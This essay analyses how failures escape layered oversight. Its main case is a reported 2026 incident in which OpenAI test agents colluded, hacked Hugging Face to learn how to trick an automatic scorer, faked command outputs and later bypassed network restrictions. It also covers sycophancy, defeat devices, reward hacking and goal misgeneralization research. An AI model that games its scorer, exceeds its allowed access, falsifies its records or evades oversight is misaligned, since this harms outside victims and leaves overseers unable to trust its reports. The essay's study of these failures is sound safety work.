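On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff connected the alert with ExploitGym and found the improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the service with new restrictions, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

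Agents had internet access again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied private code.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own infrastructure. While tracing that activity, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled, but Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

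The victim noticed the attack first, and OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began. OpenAI could have stopped them much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. This resembles the failure to act on warnings from Ignalina and before the *Challenger* launch.

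### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also gave access to two outside groups that research AI risks, METR and Redwood Research. Their assessment was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The three-person outside team spent six days at OpenAI's offices (beSpacific, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. The team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw chains of thought. Between 7 and 13 July, some 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. An unreleased model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI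 was already selling, accounted for roughly 5%.

Both investigations concluded that the agents were trying to score well on the test, but differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasizes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR and Redwood found that within four hours agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. The agents then thought they had to find a way to get a dishonest answer accepted, because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. In their written reasoning, their most common purpose for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would stop an agent that needs an answer, but not one that already has the answer and wants to disguise where it came from.

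Hugging Face reached a similar view of the agents' aims in its own post-mortem. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI went further into the causes because it could examine how the models had been trained. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible to do as intended, for instance because they depended on a web page the agent could not open. Agents that tried a forbidden workaround sometimes succeeded and earned a reward, which made them more likely to do it again. Cheating and probing of the surrounding systems both increased during training runs that contributed to the main model. ExploitGym then presented the same kind of problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

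The company calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is hard to reconcile with its own finding that the behaviour had been growing in training for weeks. METR has also documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI confined the outside investigation almost entirely to one week and to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards, the full damage or the planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They took no payment, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong still objected that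 investigators who depend on a company for access cannot be fully independent of it, and one asked for access like the NTSB's. Readers also pointed out that the team could not run the main model. The NTSB would have decided for itself how far back to look, and in this case it would surely have started in May.

### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI shut down the main model and models derived from it on 25 July. It then isolated its test systems more strictly and began moving towards automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning wherever its models have access to tools. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That seems plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate itself and already knew what to look for.

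The company also changed how it trains models, adding more penalties for misconduct and setting thresholds for intervening in a training run. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

The incident also interrupted work on new models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused training aimed at products for two weeks. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found breaches by its own models, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

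Nobody had legally forced either company to stop, which counts in favour of Shneiderman's theory. But in May, June and early July, when OpenAI had only the warning signs, it had not stopped the agents' training or testing for long.

### Delays in the other cases

Other breaches took much longer to become public. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company notified his government only on 10 September, by sending its findings to a general email inbox. OpenAI publicly confirmed the breach on 23 September, roughly three months after it happened.

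On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The first breach happened in April, so it had been secret or unknown for at least three months. Johnson lists Meta as another company whose models carried out hacks.

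The Hugging Face case went faster largely because the victim was alert and published a notice, which OpenAI could compare with its own findings. In the Australian case, OpenAI took about two months to find out and several more weeks to tell the people affected. A reporting law can shorten the second delay, and an incident board would at least be a better place to send reports than a general inbox. To shorten the first, a company has to look for misconduct that nobody has complained about.

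These delays occurred even though most of the evidence of the failures was in logs. The agents at OpenAI discussed their plans in writing, and METR and Redwood found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Nobody was reading enough of the logs in time. This is a serious problem, but money and better monitoring can reduce it.

### Careless tests or wrong objectives

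The way the tests were set up caused much of the problem. Anthropic described its evaluations as misconfigured. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible hacking tasks and removed safeguards that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and surrounding software from one of those products, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

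The tests can't be the whole explanation, though. The agents' instructions were to demonstrate a skill, and hundreds of them instead directed their efforts at obtaining a passing score, even when this meant breaking into another company. A badly built test gave them the occasion, but training had already rewarded the same pattern in ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) itself calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. It seems fair to say that OpenAI had both a careless set-up and models with a wrong objective, at least in the modest sense that their behaviour aimed at a score when the company wanted honest work. (One agent did recognize the activity as malicious and decline to take part, so the pattern was not uniform.)

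Both sides can therefore cite the incident. Defenders of the three layers can point out that investigators discovered a wrong objective by ordinary means and traced it to particular rewards in training. Alignment researchers can reply that this objective was easy to discover because the agents described it in plain English and there was a victim.

According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers investigate the worst. The investigations would concentrate on what "motives" produced the behaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. An accident board for AI would need people who can investigate these "motives" as well as specialists in computer security.

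### What the method needs

Accident investigation can begin only if somebody notices an event. A pilot who sees a mountain too close to the wing knows something has gone wrong, but a developer whose agent has cheated successfully sees a completed task and a good score, and so has no near miss to report. OpenAI found much of the cheating in its training runs only when it reviewed them again after July with a better idea of what to look for.

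Investigators also need records they can trust. Unlike an aircraft with a flight recorder, an AI agent may try to falsify the record of what it did, as OpenAI's agents did. In more than 7% of the transcripts METR and Redwood examined, an agent had deliberately made a command appear to return something it had not. These trials were easy to recognize, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the underlying records, which was fortunate. The investigators also needed AI models to read so much material, and they relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself played a small part in the attack. Readers on LessWrong drew attention to a footnote reporting that one of the models used had failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive.

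Learning from incidents also requires that society can recover from them. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its systems, and aviation survived two crashes before anyone understood the problem with the 737's rudder. Alignment researchers give irreversible harm so much weight because it leaves no chance to apply what an investigation finds.

Finally, investigators' findings about one system have to hold for the next. A new valve of the same design behaves like the old one, so a repair can protect a whole fleet for decades. AI models change sooner than that, and each new one may find a way round a restriction. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised service in early July, agents were back on the internet within two days. On 20 September, less than four weeks after the company published its plan to prevent a recurrence, an agent in training got past network restrictions again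 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

OpenAI had still applied some of the lesson. It reported the September event within five days, whereas it had taken about two months just to learn of the one in Australia. The company had become better at detecting its agents' violations, but it had not yet trained them to stay within their limits.

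## Visible failures and failures that every layer misses

The objection to Shneiderman's layers concerns failures that nobody notices, so its strength depends on what noticing a failure requires.

A failure is visible if someone able to correct it can recognize it as a failure in time to do so. That depends on who can see it, by what measure, how soon, and whether they mistake it for a success.

If a pharmacy scale reads 5% too low, every dose weighed on it comes out about 5% too strong. The patient can't tell, and the pharmacist won't find the error by weighing the powder again on the same scale. A brass reference weight would reveal it at once, but an inspector who brings one in December is too late to help a patient who took the drug in March. If the drug is a painkiller, patients may even report better relief, and the pharmacy may conclude that it is doing especially good work.

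### Rare, ignored and invisible failures

Invisible failures differ from rare ones, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose instead that the scale is accurate but jams once in 100,000 weighings. A pharmacist who sees the display freeze knows something is wrong, and the manufacturer can run more trials to estimate how often it happens. That may take a very large number of trials, as the 3/n rule shows, but each one adds information. The scale that reads low is wrong every time, and a million more weighings on it would not reveal the error.

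People may also see a failure and leave it alone. A trainee checks the pharmacy's scale with the reference weight and reports the error, but the manager keeps using the scale because no patient has complained. Deviance becomes normal in this way, and the pharmacy needs to give the trainee more authority rather than buy a better instrument. Kroll and colleagues argue that in most famous disasters, somebody knew about the hazard beforehand and the organization did not act.

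Real failures don't always fit one category. Someone may notice an odd number without realising what it means, or sense a problem without being able to name it. Researchers and companies have documented cases of both in detail.

### The health algorithm that was accurate about costs

The American health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for medical need is like the scale that reads low. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied its scores at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. It automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

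The algorithm treated Black and white patients almost equally by the measure its developer had chosen. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. A team that tested for bias by checking whether patients with equal scores had equal costs would have passed the algorithm. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses.

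The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, to predict total costs, avoidable costs and flare-ups of chronic illness. The three performed fairly similarly on ordinary measures. For instance, the patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, and those ranked highest by the illness model accounted for 12.1%. Yet Black patients made up 14.1% of the cost model's top group and 26.7% of the illness model's. A developer who compared the models only on accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that the choice mattered so much.

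Outside checks missed the bias too. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, but it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Doctors could see how ill their patients were, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Doctors probably corrected so little because they see patients one at a time, and the bias is visible only when thousands of patients are compared.

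Outside researchers found the bias because they had unusually good access. They could examine the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, and link them to medical records. The scores dated from 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019, so the failure had lasted at least about six years. The repair took much less time to devise. The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data from 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

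### The cars that recognized a test

Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, created their failure on purpose. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2017 press release *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they began work in 2006 on a diesel engine for the American market. They realized that they could not design a car that would both meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and attract enough buyers. So they wrote software to detect the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. The car kept within the limit during the test, but on the road the software turned down the emission controls and the car emitted up to 40 times as much as the law allowed. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

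American regulators had two checks on cars already in use. Manufacturers tested a sample of their own cars, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen a year in its laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither check indicated a problem. The agency had been catching manufacturers with "defeat devices" since the 1970s, and had accused Volkswagen itself of using them in 1973. It knew that companies cheated this way but could not detect it with the standard test.

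The people who discovered the fraud were not looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three cars sold in the United States. They attached portable instruments to the cars and drove them around San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco. One car was also driven nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*.

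WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one of two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The third car, a BMW, met its targets, so the problem was not simply that diesels pollute more on the road. California's regulator also tested two of the three cars in its laboratory, and the Volkswagens' results there differed sharply from their road results.

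According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, the road tests took place in spring 2013, the final report followed in May 2014, and Volkswagen's admission came on 3 September 2015. The tests were done about four years after the first of the cars went on sale, and the admission came more than two years after the tests. For much of that time, regulators knew about the gap but not its cause, because Volkswagen's staff kept offering innocent technical explanations.

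The failure was always visible to some people inside Volkswagen. In 2012 some engineers suspected that running in test mode was damaging parts of the exhaust system. According to the charging documents, they explained the software to two managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. To avoid counting every successful fraud as a visible failure, the definition has to require that somebody who sees the failure is both able and willing to correct it.

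European officials knew that diesel cars' emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory, but they generally did not conclude that defeat devices were the cause. Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament, says that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured large discrepancies in two diesel cars in 2006, and that defeat strategies came up as a possible explanation. Results for more cars became public in 2011. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) concluded that authorities had generally not considered defeat devices as a cause, and that most member states had not run additional tests to understand the gap. According to Banks's *Dieselgate* (2016), the Commission saw "no concrete evidence" that justified action after another report from the centre raised the possibility of cheating in 2013.

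The Commission did set up a working group in 2011 to develop a road test, which officials approved in October 2015. But it seems to have treated the gap mainly as a weakness in the test rather than a reason to suspect the cars. This was partly a failure to act, but that interpretation would also have given the Commission less reason to investigate the cars.

### The update that users preferred

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 lasted only a few days. The company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

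OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of them measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

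Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. Managers had to choose between these impressions and good metrics, and they released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The failure was partly visible, since testers had noticed a symptom, but nobody could yet identify the underlying problem.

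User ratings probably misled OpenAI in both training and testing. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped push the model towards agreeing with people. The company also uses these ratings, among other measures, to compare versions in trials with users. If a model had learned to win approval by flattery, the flattery would also help it do well in these trials, which should have exposed the fault.

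The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, feedback from users and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Engineering tests before release had missed the failure, the organization had discounted its best warning, and monitoring after release caught it within three days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a brief failure affects many people.

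OpenAI afterwards made sycophancy tests part of its release process and committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good. The second change is probably more useful, because a specific test can only detect a problem that somebody has already identified.

### Layers of Swiss cheese

Safety engineers don't expect one check to catch everything, so they usually put several safeguards between a hazard and the harm it could do, an approach called defence in depth. In the best-known image of this idea, from the psychologist James Reason, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

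*Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses the example of an operation on the wrong side of the body. One layer of protection is a convention for marking left and right on X-rays. Another is a rule that the surgeon marks the site when first meeting the patient, and a third is a check of the mark and the medical record in the operating theatre. Any one of these might fail on a given day, but they seldom all fail for the same patient.

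Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, points out that the holes in Reason's model open and close at random. He also surveyed 85 people who said they knew the model well, most of whom worked in health-care policy and quality management, and found that they disagreed about what it means. When asked how to make care safer, 89% agreed with plugging a hole but only 32% with adding a slice, although the model supports both.

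Kroll and colleagues reject the assumption of randomness, because an organization's structure affects where its defences fail. They also criticize the habit of multiplying components' failure probabilities, often accepted on the manufacturer's word, and then ignoring the tiny probability that results. Safeguard's *Pure reason* objects that the image is static and cannot represent the slow erosion of defences. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) defend the model in *Good and bad reasons*, concluding that it is still relevant because it directs attention to whole systems and because high-risk industries continue to use it.

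The image is compatible with the critics' main point, since every slice can be drawn with a hole in the same place. The problem arises if people assume that the holes are independent when they estimate their own safety.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose a system fails 10,000 times and three layers of checks each miss 10% of these failures. If the misses are independent, the first layer lets 1,000 failures through, the second lets through 100 of those, and the third lets through 10, or 0.1% of the original total.

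Now suppose that half of each layer's misses are the same 500 failures, which therefore always get through. Each layer's other 500 misses fall at random among the remaining 9,500 failures, a rate of about 5.3%. The chance that all three layers miss any one of these is 0.053³, or about 0.015%, which adds one or two more. In total, about 501 failures get through, or 5%. That is 50 times as many as before, although each layer still misses only 1,000 failures.

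More generally, let m be the share of failures that each layer misses and c the share that all layers miss for a common reason. If the other misses are independent, k layers together miss

c + (1 − c) × [(m − c)/(1 − c)]ᵏ

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but c stays the same. In the example, adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would reduce the number of undetected failures from 501 to 500. A cruder fourth layer that misses half of all failures, but independently of the other layers, would reduce it to about 250. Similarly, the pharmacy would gain more from one worn reference weight than from three new scales with the same factory fault.

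In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point with more extreme numbers. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, nine of the ten add no protection. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard that fails in different conditions to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

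An organization cannot easily measure c, because the failures that every layer missed do not appear in its records. In the example with a shared blind spot, the company would know of about 9,499 failures, and each layer would have missed about 5.3% of them. An analyst who assumed the layers were independent would cube that figure and estimate that one or two failures had escaped all three. In the company with independent layers, each layer would have missed 9.9% of the known failures, and the same calculation would give about ten. The company with the blind spot would therefore look safer, even though 50 times as many failures were getting through.

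### Why checks overlook the same thing

The documented cases come close to the second calculation. In each, several checks passed the system because of something they had in common.

| Failure | Checks that passed it | What they had in common | What exposed it | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health algorithm | Developer's choice of target, actuaries' comparison | Both judged predictions by cost | Records of patients' illnesses | At least six years |
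| Volkswagen's software | Manufacturers' tests of cars in use, EPA laboratory tests | Standard test procedures | Measurements on the road | About four years, then two more until the admission |
| GPT-4o update | Automated tests, trial with users | No measure of sycophancy | Feedback and monitoring after release | Three days |

Volkswagen's case is the most extreme because the software detected the emissions test and lowered the car's emissions while it ran. The EPA could have tested ten times as many cars in the same way and found nothing. Perneger notes that Reason's model emphasizes chance rather than deliberate action, so it is not a good guide to an adversary who knows where the holes are.

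Pressure can also weaken several layers at once. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, including any lost performance, and list unwillingness to accept it among the conditions in which different safeguards fail together. The same applies to Shneiderman's layers, because a company in a hurry may shorten its tests, discourage staff from raising doubts and negotiate a narrower audit.

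Alignment researchers face this problem too. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses. For example, training on human ratings relies on raters to recognize good work. If they can't, a second technique that also depends on their judgement may not help much. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, but consider them promising additions because these differ so much from the seven techniques.

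This counts in Shneiderman's favour. His layers involve people with different powers and incentives, and an outside auditor has no reason to share a product manager's wish to release on schedule. But a reviewer can be independent of a company's interests and still rely on the company's measures. The Society of Actuaries was separate from the algorithm's developer, yet it also judged the algorithm by cost. An organization considering another check would do well to ask what kind of failure it could reveal that the existing checks could not.

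### Found in the end

Defenders of the three layers can reply that people did find all of these failures. University researchers exposed two of them, in Volkswagen's case with money from a non-profit organization, and Shneiderman's third layer includes research institutes and civil-society groups. In the remaining case, users complained and the company listened. Each time, somebody used a different measure, and the correction then spread. According to the ICCT, governments in Europe, China, India, South Korea and the United States now test emissions in real driving. On this view, a blind spot lasts only until somebody measures differently, and a society with many independent observers will sooner or later have one who does.

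The reply is good, but a list of known failures can't show how many remain unknown. Sceptics need evidence of undiscovered failures, and the emissions case provides some. Once investigators had a reason to look beyond Volkswagen, they found suspicious emissions across the industry. The European Parliament's inquiry reported that most diesel vehicles seemed to use some kind of defeat strategy. The ICCT estimates that about 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions were still on Europe's roads in 2025, though high emissions don't prove that a manufacturer cheated. Predicting cost was also standard in health algorithms, so the one that Obermeyer and colleagues examined was probably not the only biased one.

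Discovery also depended a good deal on luck. The West Virginia centre had developed portable emissions equipment for heavy vehicles in the late 1990s, so a suitable instrument existed for more than a decade before anyone used it on these cars. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a dataset that outsiders rarely get. The delays also did harm. The ICCT cites an estimate that suspiciously high diesel emissions caused 124,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2024. The figure comes from modelling and covers many manufacturers, but it suggests how much harm can build up before anyone finds the cause. Some of the AI companies' breaches in 2026 also took months to come to light, even though the evidence was in their logs.

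OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster, mainly because the flattery was obvious. A slightly sycophantic model might have pleased people both in the trial and after release, and drawn few complaints. OpenAI could then have read the model's good ratings as evidence that the update had worked.

In each case a better measure was also available. Doctors knew how to count illnesses, engineers knew how to measure exhaust gas, and ordinary users could recognize flattery once there was enough of it. When users cannot judge an AI system's work, someone first has to devise such a measure. The system's developers then have to avoid training it to score well on that measure, unlike OpenAI, which trained its model to win user approval. They also have to make sure that the system cannot tell when they are using the measure, as Volkswagen's cars could.

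## What makes an objective subtly wrong

The objection to Shneiderman's layers depends on the idea of a subtly wrong objective, one that gives the intended behaviour in the situations people examined but not in others that matter. The definition also requires that the system still act competently in those other situations, while pursuing something its developers did not want.

### Other explanations for a bad refund

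Suppose a support assistant promises a customer a refund that the company does not owe. A programmer may have mixed up two price fields, which correcting the code would fix. The company may never have told the assistant that sale items cannot be refunded, a missing requirement that one more sentence in the instructions would supply. The customer may have misused the assistant by pasting in a forged note from a manager. Or the model may be too weak to follow a complicated invoice, and a more capable one would get it right.

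Now suppose the code and the instructions are correct, the customer is honest and the assistant can read the invoice. The assistant still promises the refund because promises earned good ratings in training, where customers rated the conversation before they found out whether the money would arrive. A more capable model might do more damage, since its promises would be more convincing. To rule out a lack of skill, an engineer could show the same model the same invoice, with no customer in the conversation, and ask whether the policy allows a refund. If it answers correctly, the problem was not that it misread the invoice.

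It can be hard to tell a wrong objective from a missing requirement. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test whose rules stopped the model from making a change directly, so the model found an indirect way to make it. The test scored this as a failure, while Anthropic called it creative problem solving and conceded that it could count as cheating in other contexts. When the company reworded the policy to rule out every path to the change, the behaviour disappeared. This suggests a missing requirement, because the model complied once the rule expressed what its writers meant.

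### Wrong reward, or right reward and wrong lesson

Training can produce a wrong objective because it rewards a proxy, such as raters' choices, instead of what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward hacking as optimization that shifts a model towards outputs that score higher on the proxy but lower on the intended objective. The health-care algorithm's cost predictions and GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings were both proxies that did not match what people wanted.

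A system can also learn a wrong objective when the reward is right, because several objectives may fit the reward equally well in training. The one it learns may diverge from the intended objective when circumstances change. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

A company that kept measuring the training reward after release would have a chance of noticing goal misgeneralization, because a model that has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward it was supposed to earn. Reward hacking would look like success on the same measure, because the model scores well on the bad proxy it exploits.

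### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, using simple video games. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which rewarded actions become more likely.

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, 10 of them, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. But in the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels where they had placed the coin at random, it still got past the obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

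An agent pursuing any of three goals, "reach the coin", "move right" or "go to the wall", would have earned full reward in training. To distinguish between the last two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so two parts of one small system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

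In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training had not distinguished between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape.

These failures were easy to reduce. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. DeepMind's replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin after practising on the new levels without any reward. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. Nobody has a list of the vast number of such coincidences in a language model's training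 data.

### How far to push a proxy

When the reward is a proxy, developers have to decide how hard to optimize for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimizing too hard. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies.

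The simplest way to optimize for a proxy is to generate n answers to each request and keep the one it scores highest. The larger n is, the less the chosen answers resemble what the model would ordinarily say. Researchers express this difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the new system is than the old one to give the answers it now gives. For this method, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of KL and found that the true reward, measured from a starting value of zero, closely followed

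R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here a is the initial rate at which the true reward improves, and b determines how quickly over-optimization reduces that improvement. The slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/2b, and the gain is gone at d = a/b. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.1, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Distance d | Answers to choose from, n | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 2.1 |
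| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 8 | about 2 × 10²⁸ | 1.6 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

The proxy score keeps rising down the table. At d = 10, a developer who could see only that score would think the system was better than ever, although by the true measure it would be back where it started. The experiments stopped at n = 60,000, a distance of about 3.2, so the values in the lower rows are extrapolated from the formula rather than measured.

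Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point, because each step builds on the one before. The researchers found a different formula for it, d(a − b ln d), with its own values of a and b. This curve falls more gently, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with exactly twice for the first formula.

Such a fall in the true reward happens only if the proxy goes wrong on unusual answers in particular. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer answer is always better in the training pairs, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a model optimized for its score will eventually write answers longer than anyone wants. Random error in the proxy would not produce this fall. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, half of any gain in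 the proxy score is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never drops.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that over-optimizing a proxy was likely to lower the true reward across a wide range of simulated environments. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

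More data moves the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the true reward that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would multiply the limit by only about 1.4. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the rule well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They again used a large reward model in place of people, and they reweighted or selected existing answers without training a new model on them.

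### Does capability make it worse?

The curve describes how hard developers optimize, not how capable their model is. Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger model did not over-optimize more. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxies for the true reward, in four simulations (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). As agents got larger, the true reward fell for five of the proxies, and for four of them it fell suddenly once the agents passed a certain size.

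In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones stopped on the slip road and stayed there. Stopping can produce a higher average speed. If nine cars drive at 100 km/h and one stands still, the average is 90 km/h, compared with 85 km/h if all ten drive at that speed so that the last can join. Average speed had seemed a reasonable proxy while the agents were too limited to find this solution, and tests on small agents would have given little warning.

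The two studies probably differ because Pan and colleagues' larger agents could discover a strategy that smaller ones could not. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

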